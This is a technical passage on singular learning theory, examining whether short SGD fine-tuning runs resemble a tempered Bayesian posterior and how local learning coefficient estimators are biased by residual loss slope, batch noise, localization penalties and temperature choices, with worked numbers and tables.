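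In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025) prove a general form of this result, which they call the law of balance. It holds for any two groups of weights where multiplying one group and dividing the other by the same factor doesn't change the loss on any example. ReLU layers have this symmetry, as do the key and query matrices in a transformer's attention layers. In the two-weight model, all of SGD's long-run probability lies on the lines |u| = |v|, which have no area. A posterior has positive density everywhere, at any temperature. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between SGD's long-run distribution and a posterior, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is therefore infinite in both directions.

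The two can still make similar predictions, since all pairs with the same product give the same model. Ziyin and colleagues find that the most likely value of the product differs from the best one by an amount proportional to η/S, and they conclude that SGD is a good Bayesian sampler only at a small learning rate. A mismatch in weight space matters for SLT even if the predictions agree, because the volumes in SLT are volumes of weights.

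In the constructed run, balancing hardly begins. If G varies between examples with a variance of 100 and its average is negligible, G² averages about 6 for a batch of 16, and 375 steps shrink u² − v² by about two parts in ten million. Balancing would take more than a billion steps. Weight decay of strength 0.01 acts faster but still removes less than 0.02% of the difference. Ziyin and colleagues' two-weight example had settled after 500 steps, which requires η²G² to be around 1/500 or larger. Here it is around 6·10⁻¹⁰. After a few hundred steps of plain SGD at this learning rate, the difference between the squares in a LoRA adapter is still almost exactly its value at initialization. The run matches neither SGD's long-run distribution in this direction nor the posterior.

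Degenerate directions can also stop SGD. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, by Corlouer and Macé, compares the final weights of SGD with the posterior in models with one or two weights. Each model multiplies its input by a polynomial f of the weights, so the gradient of every example's loss is proportional to the gradient of f. Near a line of minima where f is proportional to the distance from the line, the gradient of f is not zero, so batch noise keeps pushing the weights off the line. In the experiments, they zigzagged along it towards the most degenerate point, as the posterior does with more data. Where f is proportional to the square of the distance, its gradient is zero on the line. Every example's gradient is then zero too, so there is no batch noise, and the weights stayed spread out along the line while the posterior concentrated at the most degenerate point.

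The results for a single weight were also mixed. With a high enough learning rate, runs escaped from an ordinary quadratic minimum to a degenerate one, and the share still at the quadratic minimum fell exponentially. When both minima were degenerate, no run escaped during the simulations. Corlouer and Macé note that their models are very different from neural networks and that developers do not usually train large language models to convergence.

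Even when it doesn't get stuck, SGD approaches degenerate minima slowly. On the loss u², at η = 10⁻⁵, halving the distance to the minimum takes about 35,000 steps from any distance. On u⁴, halving it from 0.1 takes 3.75 million steps, and the next halving takes four times as long. The posterior puts more mass near the minimum of u⁴ because the loss is flatter there, but that flatness also makes the gradient very small. In a short run, SGD may therefore make less progress towards the more degenerate of two minima.

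Deep linear networks show another way for a run to stop early. Such a network learns a target matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components) one after another, starting with the largest. Between one and the next, the loss stays almost constant because the weights are near a saddle, a point with zero gradient that is not a minimum. For two layers without noise, a component of strength s grows at the rate 2(s − w)w, where w is the part learned so far. If two components of strength 5 and 1 both start at 0.001, the second is 1.4% learned when the first reaches 99%. A developer who stopped there could see a flat loss curve and a small gradient, but the weights would be neither near a minimum nor typical of a posterior.

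Corlouer and colleagues find that adding SGD's noise to this analysis changes how long each component takes to learn but not the order. With noise-free training labels, each component's long-run distribution collapses to a single point, as it does without gradient noise. With noisy labels, it is approximately a Boltzmann distribution, which is the form of a tempered posterior, though they suspect that it may also collapse with further training. The relaxation times above use a continuous approximation, and in one of the paper's comparisons, SGD took 200 units of time to learn all the components while a simulation of the continuous process took 30.

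### Evidence that SGD resembles a posterior

The best-known experimental evidence that SGD resembles Bayesian sampling is *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis, 2020). Hennick and De Baerdemacker cite this evidence and offer a theory to explain the resemblance. Such evidence shows that SGD can reach solutions a posterior would favour, but it doesn't show that SGD does so within a few hundred steps from a pretrained model.

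In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that the weights of the networks they trained moved faster than that at first and more slowly later. They explain the slowdown by comparing SGD to a fluid seeping through a porous material, where the regions of low loss are the pores and the LLC measures how their volume scales.

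The mathematics begins with the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the distribution of weights over many runs changes with time. The gradient moves probability downhill and diffusion spreads it out. To get slow diffusion, they replace the time derivative with a fractional derivative, a weighted sum of all past changes in which older ones count less. At a steady state nothing changes any more, so this term is zero and the rest of the equation has a familiar solution. If the diffusion coefficient D is constant in a region, the steady state there is

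p(w) ∝ exp(−γL_n(w)/D),

where γ is now the strength of the pull downhill. This is a tempered posterior with a flat prior and b = γ/D. With γ = 1, raising p to the power nD gives the ordinary likelihood, and multiplying by a prior gives the posterior.

The temperature varies by region because D depends on the LLC, λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker set D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d), where ξ is the length scale over which they average and d is the spectral dimension, a measure of how quickly SGD spreads into the available volume. Two regions with different λ generally have different temperatures, so the formula does not give one tempered posterior for the whole weight space. In their interpretation, SGD differs from the posterior because it can't reasonably reach some regions and so concentrates in others.

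To test the relation, they trained a small ReLU network 500 times from different random weights on 512 points from two interleaved half-circles. They discarded the runs that had not converged, grouped the remaining solutions into clusters, and used SGLD to approximate the posterior. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did, but after the correction the two distributions over clusters agreed closely, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because SGLD started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and LLC, and the test therefore could not detect parts of the posterior that SGD never reaches. They also chose ξ to make the theoretical SGD distribution fit the observed one.

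Each of these runs took only 800 steps (200 epochs of four steps, with batches of 128), but the learning rate was 0.01, a thousand times that of the constructed run. The product of learning rate and steps, which sets the relaxation in the quadratic model, is 8 for these runs and 0.00375 for the constructed one. Their apparent support for the posterior picture may therefore not extend to short runs with much smaller learning rates.

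Two other experiments come closer to fine-tuning. One took small language models already converged on a collection of children's stories and trained them for another 1,000 steps on the same stories, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. These settings match the constructed run's, but there was no new loss to move the minimum. The other gave pretrained image classifiers a new output layer, trained it with Adam until the loss levelled off, and then ran 2,000 steps of SGD. Both experiments tested the law for the distance travelled and found a good fit. For one of the image models, a ResNet18, the fitted exponent was 0.004, so the distance after 2,000 steps was only about 3% greater than after the first. Neither experiment compared the final weights with a posterior.

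The theory assumes large batches and plain SGD, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker call it incomplete for Adam. In their tests on handwritten digits, the LLC correlated strongly with the distance travelled under SGD but not under Adam. The relation between λ and diffusion need not hold early in training, when the gradient dominates the motion. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also assume that a steady state exists, and prove that there is none if the distance keeps a small component that grows linearly with time. They leave the question of how long SGD takes to reach a steady state to future work. A short fine-tuning run moves almost linearly in its flatter directions, so it is in the early phase that the theory doesn't cover.

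If their equation is right, the relaxation times for plain SGD may even be underestimates, because a process with this kind of memory approaches its steady state along a power law rather than exponentially. With a fractional derivative of order 1/2, reaching 1% of the initial displacement takes about a hundred times as long as reaching 10%, compared with twice as long for exponential decay.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* also supports the posterior picture, because it describes a drift towards more singular minimizers. In this August 2026 paper, Martin Larsson sorts the minimizers of a loss into layers by their LLC and multiplicity, and derives a candidate for the motion within each layer when the loss strongly outweighs the noise. For example, with the loss u²v², weights on the u-axis at a distance u from the centre jitter quickly in the v direction,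 in a valley whose steepness is proportional to u². The valley is wider near the centre, so the jitter pushes the weights that way with a force proportional to 1/u. The candidate motion stops once they reach the centre.

Larsson assumes that the process starts on the set of minimizers and that the noise is equally strong in all directions. He does not prove that the actual process converges to his candidate limit. He also leaves open what happens near a set of minimizers and what happens when the noise covariance equals the Hessian. The last case matters because *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* found that SGD got stuck under such noise.

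Even if the theorem extended to SGD, the drift would be too slow for the constructed run. With C = 100 in every direction, noise moves a weight by about η·√(375·C/S) ≈ 0.0005 in 375 steps. The force towards the centre acts on the same time scale as the noise, so moving 0.1 along the valley would take roughly 16 million steps.

### Choosing a temperature for an unfinished run

A run stopped early may not match a tempered posterior at any single temperature, even one chosen without the formula b = 2S/(ηC). Suppose two directions, with curvatures 100 and 1, each start 0.01 from the minimum. After 375 steps of plain SGD, the first is 0.0069 from the minimum and the second is 0.00996 from it. The typical distance under a tempered posterior is 1/√(bh), where h is the curvature, so the first direction needs b ≈ 210 and the second needs b ≈ 10,000.

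A tempered posterior does not fit the runs along a single direction either. With h = C = 100, repeated runs typically end within 0.0004 of a point 0.0069 from the minimum, on the side where they started. The posterior with b = 210 has a standard deviation of 0.0069, but it is centred on the minimum, so half of its draws fall on the other side. Changing the temperature changes the posterior's width but does not move its centre.

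A prior centred on the pretrained weights can bring the tempered posterior closer to the distribution SGD reaches after a short run. Assume again that the noise has the same variance C in every direction, let T be the number of steps, and give the prior a standard deviation of σ = η·√(CT/S). With b = S/(ηC), half the long-run value, the posterior leaves a fraction 1/(1 + ηhT) of the initial displacement in a direction with curvature h, and SGD leaves exp(−ηhT). The two fractions are practically equal at h = 1. At h = 100 the posterior leaves 73% and SGD leaves 69%, and the variances agree about as well. The fractions differ substantially only in steep directions, such as h = 1,000, where the posterior leaves 21% and SGD leaves 2%. The approximation works because stopping early acts much like a penalty on the distance from the starting point.

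In this simple model, a tempered posterior can describe an unfinished run, but only with a prior that the run itself determines, and λ has little influence in that posterior. With this prior, a direction with curvature h adds ½·log(1 + ηhT) to the local free energy, which is 0.16 nats for h = 100 and 0.002 nats for h = 1. By comparison, the term λ·log b would be 4.8 nats for an ordinary quadratic direction (λ = 1/2) with C = 100. The logarithmic term dominates only when ηhT is much larger than 1, which in the constructed run means curvatures well above 270.

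In this description too, training longer differs from adding data. New examples would increase b, whereas further steps widen the prior and leave b unchanged, because b depends only on the batch size, the learning rate and the noise. The trade-off between n·L_n and λ·log n therefore can't support a prediction that fine-tuning will move from a simple solution to a complex one as it continues. Training for 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻³ would raise ηT to 3 and lower the curvature at which ηhT equals 1 from 270 to about 0.3. Many more directions would then come close to equilibrium, but the directions with no curvature, which make the model singular, still would not.

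## What the LLC estimator returns when the loss is still falling

Whether or not SGD behaves like a posterior, the LLC estimator compares the loss at the checkpoint w* with the average loss of weights sampled around it. If the loss still slopes at w*, the sampled weights drift downhill, and their average loss can be lower than the loss at w*. If the loss is quadratic near w*, an exact formula gives the size of this effect.

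### Slope and curvature in one direction

Let x be the distance from w* along one direction, and let the loss near w* be

L(w*) + gx + ax²/2,

with gradient g and curvature a. The localized posterior is then proportional to

exp(−b(gx + ax²/2) − γx²/2).

Completing the square shows that, as long as ba + γ is positive, this is a Gaussian with mean −bg/(ba + γ) and variance 1/(ba + γ). The samples therefore centre on a point downhill from w*, where the pull of the slope balances the curvature and the penalty.

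The average excess loss is g times the average of x, plus a/2 times the average of x². The average of x² is the variance plus the square of the mean. Substituting these values and multiplying by b gives

λ̂ = ½·ba/(ba + γ) − b²g²(ba + 2γ)/(2(ba + γ)²).

The first part is the complexity term, which is the whole estimate when g is zero. It is close to ½ if ba is much larger than γ and close to 0 if ba is much smaller. The second part is the slope term, which lowers the estimate whenever g is not zero.

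In a model with many weights, the estimate is the sum of one such expression for each principal axis of the curvature. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) give the sum of the complexity terms and identify it as half of MacKay's (1992) "effective number of well-determined parameters". Their formula has no slope term because they measure the loss against the checkpoint's own predictions.

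When a is positive and the penalty is weak, the slope term is approximately b times the amount by which the loss can still fall locally. The parabola has its minimum at x = −g/a, where the loss is g²/(2a) lower than at w*. As γ goes to zero, the slope term approaches b times this difference, or b·g²/(2a), and the complexity term approaches ½.

This does not depend on the quadratic shape. Let L_min be the lowest loss in the basin that the chain explores. Adding and subtracting L_min gives

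λ̂ = b(E[L] − L_min) − b(L(w*) − L_min).

With a weak penalty, the first part is approximately the estimate at the minimum, which is 1/4 for the loss u⁴. At b = 690, a checkpoint at u = 0.1 has a loss 0.0001 nats above the minimum, so the estimate is 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18. At u = 0.2, the loss is 0.0016 nats above the minimum and the estimate is 0.25 − 1.10 = −0.85, although the minimum and its λ are the same.

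Suppose a fine-tuned checkpoint's loss is 0.05 nats above the nearest minimum. With 6,000 examples and β = 1/log n, b is 6,000/log 6,000 ≈ 690, and the estimate falls by about 34. Lau and colleagues used β = 1/log 100 for a small language model they had trained in batches of 100. Replacing n with the batch size as well gives b = 100/log 100 ≈ 21.7, and the estimate then falls by only about 1.1. Lowering b shrinks the slope term but also changes which weights the posterior covers, so choosing b and γ involves a trade-off.

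These figures assume that the gap and L_n use the same unit. If answers are 300 tokens long, a gap of 0.05 nats per token is 15 nats per example, and the slope term exceeds 10,000 at b = 690.

In the constructed run, a direction with curvature 100 that starts 0.01 from its minimum is still 0.0069 away after 375 steps of plain SGD. This leaves a loss gap of 0.0024 nats. At b = 690, the direction's slope term is 1.6, more than three times what it can contribute at most to the complexity term. For the same starting distance, the gap is largest at a curvature of about 133, because steeper directions have mostly converged and flatter ones had little excess loss to begin with. About twenty directions of that curvature are enough to produce a total gap of 0.05 nats.

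A small slope term is normal even at an exact minimum of the population loss, because the training loss has its minimum at different weights. In a regular model with d parameters that can reproduce the data distribution, the training loss at the population minimum is on average about d/(2n) above its lowest value. Since λ = d/2 in such a model, multiplying this gap by n/log n gives a slope term of λ/log n, which is 11% of λ at 6,000 examples. With λ = 500, sampling noise alone produces a gap of about 0.08 nats, so a gap of 0.05 nats would be a minor error. With λ = 20, a gap of 0.05 nats would make the slope term larger than λ.

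### Negative estimates and misleading positive ones

The estimate is negative when the slope term is larger than the complexity term. A volume exponent cannot be negative, so a negative estimate must be wrong. Lau and colleagues give two possible causes. Either w* is not near a local minimum, or it is, but the SGLD chain has moved to a region with lower loss.

They suggest a smaller step size, a shorter chain or a larger γ. They warn that the first two risk too little exploration and that a large γ can overwhelm the signal from the loss. All three keep the samples near w* without bringing w* closer to a minimum. When γ is very large, both terms in the formula shrink in proportion to 1/γ, so the estimate approaches zero at any checkpoint.

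In *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Barajas-Solano (2026) attributes small and possibly negative estimates early in training to the first cause. The networks learned to solve a heat equation, with a loss that measures how much their output violates the equation. Barajas-Solano trained them with Adam for 50,000 steps and estimated the LLC every 10,000. After the early checkpoints, the estimates were close to 9.5 for every batch size and learning rate.

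The probability model in that experiment had an adjustable error size σ. Estimates at σ = 0.01 were often negative, so Barajas-Solano rejected that value and used σ = 1. The loss is proportional to 1/σ², so the change divides any remaining loss gap by 10,000. Negative estimates can therefore disappear even if the weights are no closer to a minimum.

The estimate can be negative even without a slope, at a saddle where g is zero but some directions curve downwards. For a = −0.1, b = 690 and γ = 100, ba + γ is 31 and the complexity term is −1.1. If a is below −γ/b, here about −0.145, the quadratic formula no longer applies because the penalty is too weak to keep the chain near the saddle. The chain then keeps moving downhill until the loss stops falling.

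A positive estimate shows only that the complexity term is larger than the slope term. In a model with 1,000 directions in which ba is much larger than γ, the complexity terms add up to about 500. The estimate then stays positive until the checkpoint is 0.72 nats above the minimum at b = 690, or 23 nats above it at b = 21.7. A low b therefore makes negative estimates rare without bringing the checkpoints any closer to the minimum.

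Differences between positive estimates can be just as misleading. Suppose the pretrained model is 0.5 nats above the nearest minimum of the fine-tuning loss and the fine-tuned model is 0.05 nats above the same minimum. With a complexity term of 500 for both and b = 690, the estimates are 155 and 466. A researcher could take this tripling to mean that fine-tuning produced a more complex solution, but the whole increase comes from the smaller slope term.

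Discarding negative estimates does not solve this problem, because it keeps every checkpoint whose slope term is slightly smaller than its complexity term. Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and diverging chains by hand in their experiments with a ResNet18 image classifier, and report that such cases were rare.

### Estimating λ without a reference loss

The slope term arises because the estimator subtracts L(w*), which is above the local minimum loss, L_min. When the penalty is weak, subtracting L_min instead would remove the slope term, but nobody knows L_min for an unfinished run. A different estimator avoids the subtraction.

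Near a minimum, the average excess loss is about λ/b, and its derivative with respect to b is −λ/b². For a posterior proportional to exp(−bL) times a prior, that derivative is also minus the variance of the loss. Setting the two equal gives

λ ≈ b²·Var(L).

Adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance, so L_min drops out. The relation is exact for the two simplest cases. Under exp(−bu²) the variance of u² is 1/(2b²), and under exp(−bu⁴) the variance of u⁴ is 1/(4b²). Multiplying by b² gives 1/2 and 1/4, as before.

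Imai (2019) proposed this estimator in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* and proved that it converges to λ as n grows if β is a constant divided by log n. The error shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so more data improves the estimate slowly. Averaging over m independent simulated datasets divides the estimate's variance by m.

Watanabe had already proposed an estimator that compares the average log-likelihood at two temperatures, where the reference loss also cancels. Imai's variance estimator is the limit of Watanabe's as the two temperatures approach each other. Imai compared the two estimators on a mixture of two normal distributions fitted to data from a single normal distribution, for which the exact λ is 0.75. Over 1,000 simulations, Imai's estimator averaged 0.835 with 50 data points and 0.764 with 1,000. Watanabe's averaged 0.777 with 1,000 points when the second value of β was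 twice the first. When the two values differed by only 10%, its results had a standard deviation of 0.89.

Imai sampled the whole posterior of a small model, so the test involved neither a checkpoint nor a localizing penalty. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, examines what happens at a checkpoint where the loss is still falling. In the simplest case the loss is an exact plane with gradient vector g and no curvature. The localized posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/γ in every direction and centre −bg/γ. The two estimators then return

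mean-based: −b²‖g‖²/γ

variance-based: +b²‖g‖²/γ.

Neither number measures degeneracy, since a plane has no minimum. The variance-based estimate is positive because the samples spread up and down the slope and therefore differ in loss.

With curvature a, Cai's result for one direction is

b²·Var(L) = ½·(ba/(ba + γ))² + b²γ²g²/(ba + γ)³.

The second part, which comes from the slope, contains γ², so it vanishes quickly if ba is much larger than γ. The table compares the two estimators for g = 0.1, b = 690 and γ = 100, the penalty Lau and colleagues used for their language model.

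| Curvature a | Mean-based: complexity term | Mean-based: slope term | Mean-based estimate | Variance-based: curvature part | Variance-based: slope part | Variance-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47.6 | −47.6 | 0 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 3.4 | −3.0 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.50 | about 0 | 0.50 |

In the two curved directions, the variance route gives close to the correct ½ even though the checkpoint is not at a minimum. It does not require knowing the floor, and it nearly removes the effect of the slope where the chain can reach the bottom of the basin. In the flat direction the chain cannot reach a bottom, so the slope determines the whole estimate. At these settings, the penalty outweighs the curvature in directions where a is below 0.145, and the constructed run makes the least progress in those directions.

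The sign of the variance-based estimate doesn't reveal the problem either. In the case where the mean-based estimate is −47.6, which nobody would accept as a learning coefficient, the variance-based estimate is +47.6, which looks like the coefficient of a model with about 95 constrained directions. At the saddle with a = −0.1, the variance-based estimate is +2.5.

### Mini-batch noise in the variance

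In practice, researchers evaluate the loss on small batches, so two evaluations at the same weights differ. This noise mostly averages out in the mean-based estimator, but in the variance-based estimator it adds to the variance, which the estimator then multiplies by b².

Cai demonstrates the problem on the loss u² with b = 10,000. The simulation averaged 64 loss evaluations at each sampled weight, each with noise of standard deviation 0.002. This noise adds 10⁸·0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the raw variance estimate, which came out at 6.8 when it should have been about ½. The mean-based estimate, which used the lowest loss seen along the chain as L_min, was worse at 11.0 because noise lowered that minimum by about 0.001.

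To correct for the noise, Cai evaluates the loss several times at the same weights, each time on a fresh batch. The spread among these repeats measures the noise. Cai subtracts its contribution from the raw variance and calls the result the Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE). On the u² example, SIVE gave 0.58. Most of the remaining excess comes from the sampler's finite step size, which alone raises the expected value to 0.55.

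Cai proves that, on average, the correction recovers the noise-free variance of the loss along whatever path the chain took, even if the chain has not reached equilibrium. The proof does not show that the path represents the localized posterior. If the chain samples the posterior badly, the correction still recovers the variance along the path, but this may differ from the variance under the posterior.

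### Five networks over 100 epochs

Cai applied both kinds of estimator to five small ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network was trained with plain SGD for 100 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 64. Cai saved a checkpoint after every epoch and ran five SGLD chains from each, with b = 10,000. The networks started from random weights, so they are not fine-tuned models, but their training was clearly unfinished at the early checkpoints.

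The mean-based estimate with L(w*) as reference followed the pattern of the slope term:

| Epoch | Training loss | Mean-based estimate | Raw variance | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.303 | −15,513 | 5,709 | 4,650 |
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 9 | 0.236 | 15 | 1,955 | 296 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

Dividing the first estimate by b shows that the loss along the chain averaged 1.55 nats less than at the starting weights. The sampler had in effect trained the network, lowering its loss from 2.30 to about 0.75. The average estimate turned positive at epoch 9, although the training loss would still fall by a factor of 14 by epoch 100. It turned positive because the sampler's noise now raised the loss more than the downhill drift lowered it.

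The estimate depends on the choice of reference loss as much as on the sampling. At epoch 9, the same average loss gives an estimate of 15 if the reference is the checkpoint's own loss, 184 if it is the lowest loss on the chain, and 1,924 if it is the lowest loss reached by chains started from the final checkpoint. From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the first estimate rises while the other two fall, so a researcher could report either growing or shrinking complexity from the same samples.

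The variance estimates need no reference, but correcting them for batch noise changes their trend. In all five networks, the corrected variance fell by 86 to 88% to a minimum between epochs 37 and 49, then rose by 28 to 39% by epoch 100. The raw variance fell over the last 60 epochs in every network because the decline in batch noise outweighed this rise. Batch noise made up 55% of the raw variance at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40 and 59% at epoch 100.

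To check whether the pattern was specific to one penalty, Cai repeated the measurement at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with four localization widths. The early fall and late rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width. A volume exponent should not depend on the width, but the measured values varied greatly with it. At epoch 40, the average corrected variance was 65 at the narrowest width and 840 at the widest, which was eight times as wide.

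The penalty's widths were large. At the main setting, its standard deviation equals the root-mean-square size of the network's weights. At the epochs in this check, the root-mean-square distance of the sampled weights from the checkpoint matched that standard deviation to within about 1%, which is roughly what the penalty alone would produce. So in most directions the penalty, not the loss, limited how far the samples spread, and the slope can affect the variance estimator most in those directions.

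Cai also tried to separate slope from curvature by computing the full gradient at each checkpoint and subtracting its linear prediction from the losses along the chain. After the subtraction, the late rise remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations. At the main width, the rise of 48 was the sum of −65 from the remaining variance, −167 from the variance of the linear part and +280 from the covariance between them. Because the covariance is so large, the subtraction does not isolate the curvature either, and Cai treats it only as a diagnostic.

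The trough and rebound are therefore reproducible with this measurement on this kind of network, but the evidence does not connect them to degeneracy. Cai interprets the corrected variance as a measurement at a stated width, and uses λ only when the checkpoint is a minimum and b is large enough for the samples to concentrate around it.

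## What localization and temperature settings can repair

Researchers who estimate the LLC at unfinished checkpoints address the slope problem with two sampler settings, localization and tempering. Localization adds a penalty that can keep the sampler away from lower-loss weights far from the checkpoint. The sampler doesn't need to explore the whole weight space because the LLC describes only the checkpoint's surroundings. Tempering lowers b, which weakens the sampler's preference for lower loss. At b = 690, weights with a loss 0.05 nats lower are about 10¹⁵ times as probable, but at b = 21.7 they are only three times as probable, so the samples drift toward lower loss much less.

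### A hard ball in the theory, a soft penalty in practice

In the theory, the local free energy is an integral over a closed ball around w*, so weights outside the ball do not count. Lau and colleagues start from an "idealized" estimator, which subtracts n·L_n(w*) from the free energy of the ball and divides by log n. Nobody can compute that free energy for a large network, and confining a sampler to a ball is hard. They therefore replace the ball with the quadratic penalty, which makes distant weights less probable without excluding any.

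Watanabe's theorems require a bounded set of weights, so they do not cover this distribution. Lau and colleagues state that its free energy has the same form as Watanabe's formula, with some coefficient in front of log n. They conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC under conditions on γ that nobody has worked out yet.

The replacement matters when a deeper minimum lies nearby. Suppose a minimum at distance 1 from w* is 0.01 nats deeper. At γ = 1, the penalty there is 0.5 nats regardless of b, while the lower loss contributes 0.01·b nats in its favor, or 6.9 nats at b = 690. If the two minima have similar shapes, nearly all exact samples would then come from the deeper one. A ball of radius 0.5 around w* would exclude the deeper minimum.

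A hard ball would not remove the slope term, though. With a single weight, the ball is an interval of half-width R around w*. If the loss has slope g and no curvature, the estimate is close to 1 − bgR when bgR is large. For b = 690 and g = R = 0.1, that is −5.9. The samples pile up at the edge where the loss is lowest, and their average distance from that edge contributes the 1 in the formula.

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, acknowledge that with these modifications the estimator is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, and they tested it by experiment instead. They compared SGLD at γ = 1 with a slower sampler that uses the full gradient and corrects its own numerical errors. On a small ReLU network, the two agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Furman and Lau ran both samplers at the weights that had generated the data,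 an exact minimum of the population loss, so the test doesn't show whether the two would agree at weights where the loss still slopes.

### Where the default temperature comes from

The default β = 1/log n comes from a method for estimating the free energy. Define

F(β) = −log ∫ φ(w)·exp(−βnL_n(w)) dw.

F(0) is zero because the prior integrates to one, and F(1) is the free energy. The derivative of F at β is the average of nL_n under the posterior with that β. The free energy is therefore the mean of these averages over all β from 0 to 1. Since the average keeps falling as β rises, it equals the free energy at exactly one value, β*. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) sets out this argument.

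Let β* be the inverse temperature at which the average of nL_n equals the free energy. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, proved that β*·log n approaches 1 as n grows. To leading order, the average of nL_n at inverse temperature β is n·L_n(w₀) + λ/β, where w₀ is a best setting of the weights, and the free energy is n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n, so the two match when β = 1/log n. Watanabe's criterion, WBIC, is the average of nL_n at this β. At a finite n, β* can differ from 1/log n, and *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) calls finding it "a challenging task".

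Estimating λ, unlike estimating the free energy, does not require exactly this temperature. Imai gives Watanabe's expansion for β = c/log n with any positive constant c. Multiplying the average excess of nL_n by β gives λ plus a random error proportional to √β. Cutting β to a tenth of its default therefore stays within the theorem and reduces the random error, if n is large enough.

If a researcher sets b = 21.7 for every dataset, the posterior stops concentrating as n grows, and the estimate does not converge to λ in any limit. For the constructed run's 6,000 examples, b = 21.7 makes β about 32 times smaller than the default.

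### Why the penalty cannot fix a curved direction

The slope-and-curvature formula from the previous section shows what each setting does. In a direction with curvature a = 10 and gradient g = 1, the checkpoint is 0.05 nats above the bottom of the parabola, and the correct contribution to λ is ½.

| b | γ | Complexity term | Slope term | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 690 | 1 | 0.500 | 34.5 | −34.0 |
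| 690 | 300 | 0.479 | 34.4 | −34.0 |
| 21.7 | 1 | 0.498 | 1.085 | −0.59 |
| 21.7 | 100 | 0.342 | 0.977 | −0.63 |
| 21.7 | 300 | 0.210 | 0.720 | −0.51 |
| 2.17 | 1 | 0.478 | 0.108 | 0.37 |
| 2.17 | 300 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.02 |

At b = 21.7, raising γ from 1 to 300 barely changes the estimate, because the penalty shrinks both terms. It shrinks the complexity term faster, so the ratio of the slope term to the complexity term rises from 2.2 at γ = 1 to 3.4 at γ = 300.

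The ratio of the slope term to the complexity term rises from bg²/a under a weak penalty to 2bg²/a under a very strong one. In this direction, the estimate is therefore negative for every γ if b is above 10 and positive for every γ if b is below 5. If b is between 5 and 10, a stronger penalty can turn a positive estimate negative. At b = 7, for example, the estimate is +0.14 at γ = 1 and −0.03 at γ = 300.

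A researcher can reduce the slope term by lowering b and γ in proportion. The slope term then falls in proportion to b, while the complexity term stays the same because it depends on γ and b only through their ratio γ/b.

Tempering also repairs the misleading comparison in the previous section. Both models had a complexity term of 500, but their estimates at b = 690 were 155 and 466 because the models were 0.5 and 0.05 nats above the minimum. At b = 21.7, the estimates would be 489 and 499 if the complexity terms stayed near 500. If the complexity terms were 20, the estimates would be 9 and 19, so a researcher would still see one estimate about twice the other only because of the slope.

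The spread of the samples limits how far b can be lowered. At γ = 1, their standard deviation in the direction above is 0.07 when b = 21.7 and 0.21 when b = 2.17. In a flat direction it is 1/√γ, which is 1 at this γ and far larger than a typical weight in a language model. The formula assumes that the loss stays quadratic over that distance.

### Flat directions and directions that curve downwards

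Where the loss has a slope but no curvature, stronger localization shrinks the slope term, b²g²/γ, without changing the complexity term, which is correctly zero. For g = 1 and b = 21.7, the slope term falls from 471 at γ = 1 to 4.7 at γ = 100 and 1.6 at γ = 300. Raising the temperature helps even more here, because it lowers b and the slope term is proportional to b².

This case also gives an upper limit. For a given gradient, the slope term is largest when the curvature is zero, so if no direction curves downwards, all the slope terms together cannot exceed

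b²‖g‖²/γ,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the full gradient. With ‖g‖ = 1, the limit is 4.7 at b = 21.7 and γ = 100, but 476,100 at b = 690 and γ = 1. The true total can be far below the limit if the gradient lies mostly in steep directions.

Along a direction where the loss curves downwards, as at the saddle in the previous section, the penalty keeps the chain near the checkpoint only if γ exceeds b|a|. For a = −1, γ must exceed 21.7 at b = 21.7 and 690 at b = 690.

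A downward direction lowers the estimate even when γ is above the threshold b|a|. Its complexity term is −½·b|a|/(γ − b|a|), which is −½ when γ is twice the threshold and −0.05 when γ is eleven times the threshold. At twice the threshold, each downward direction cancels the contribution of one properly curved direction. A checkpoint near a saddle can therefore have a lower estimate than a minimum with the same number of constrained directions, and a researcher could mistake the lower estimate for evidence of a simpler solution.

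### What remains of the learning coefficient

The settings that suppress the slope also change what the estimate measures. Every quadratic direction adds ½ to the asymptotic λ, but it adds about ½ to the complexity term only if its curvature is well above γ/b. A direction with curvature exactly γ/b adds ¼.

Suppose a minimum has 100 directions at each of the curvatures 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so that λ = 250. At b = 21.7, the estimate is 191 for γ = 1, 92 for γ = 100 and 69 for γ = 300. Each estimate correctly gives half the number of directions steeper than a threshold that the researcher chose.

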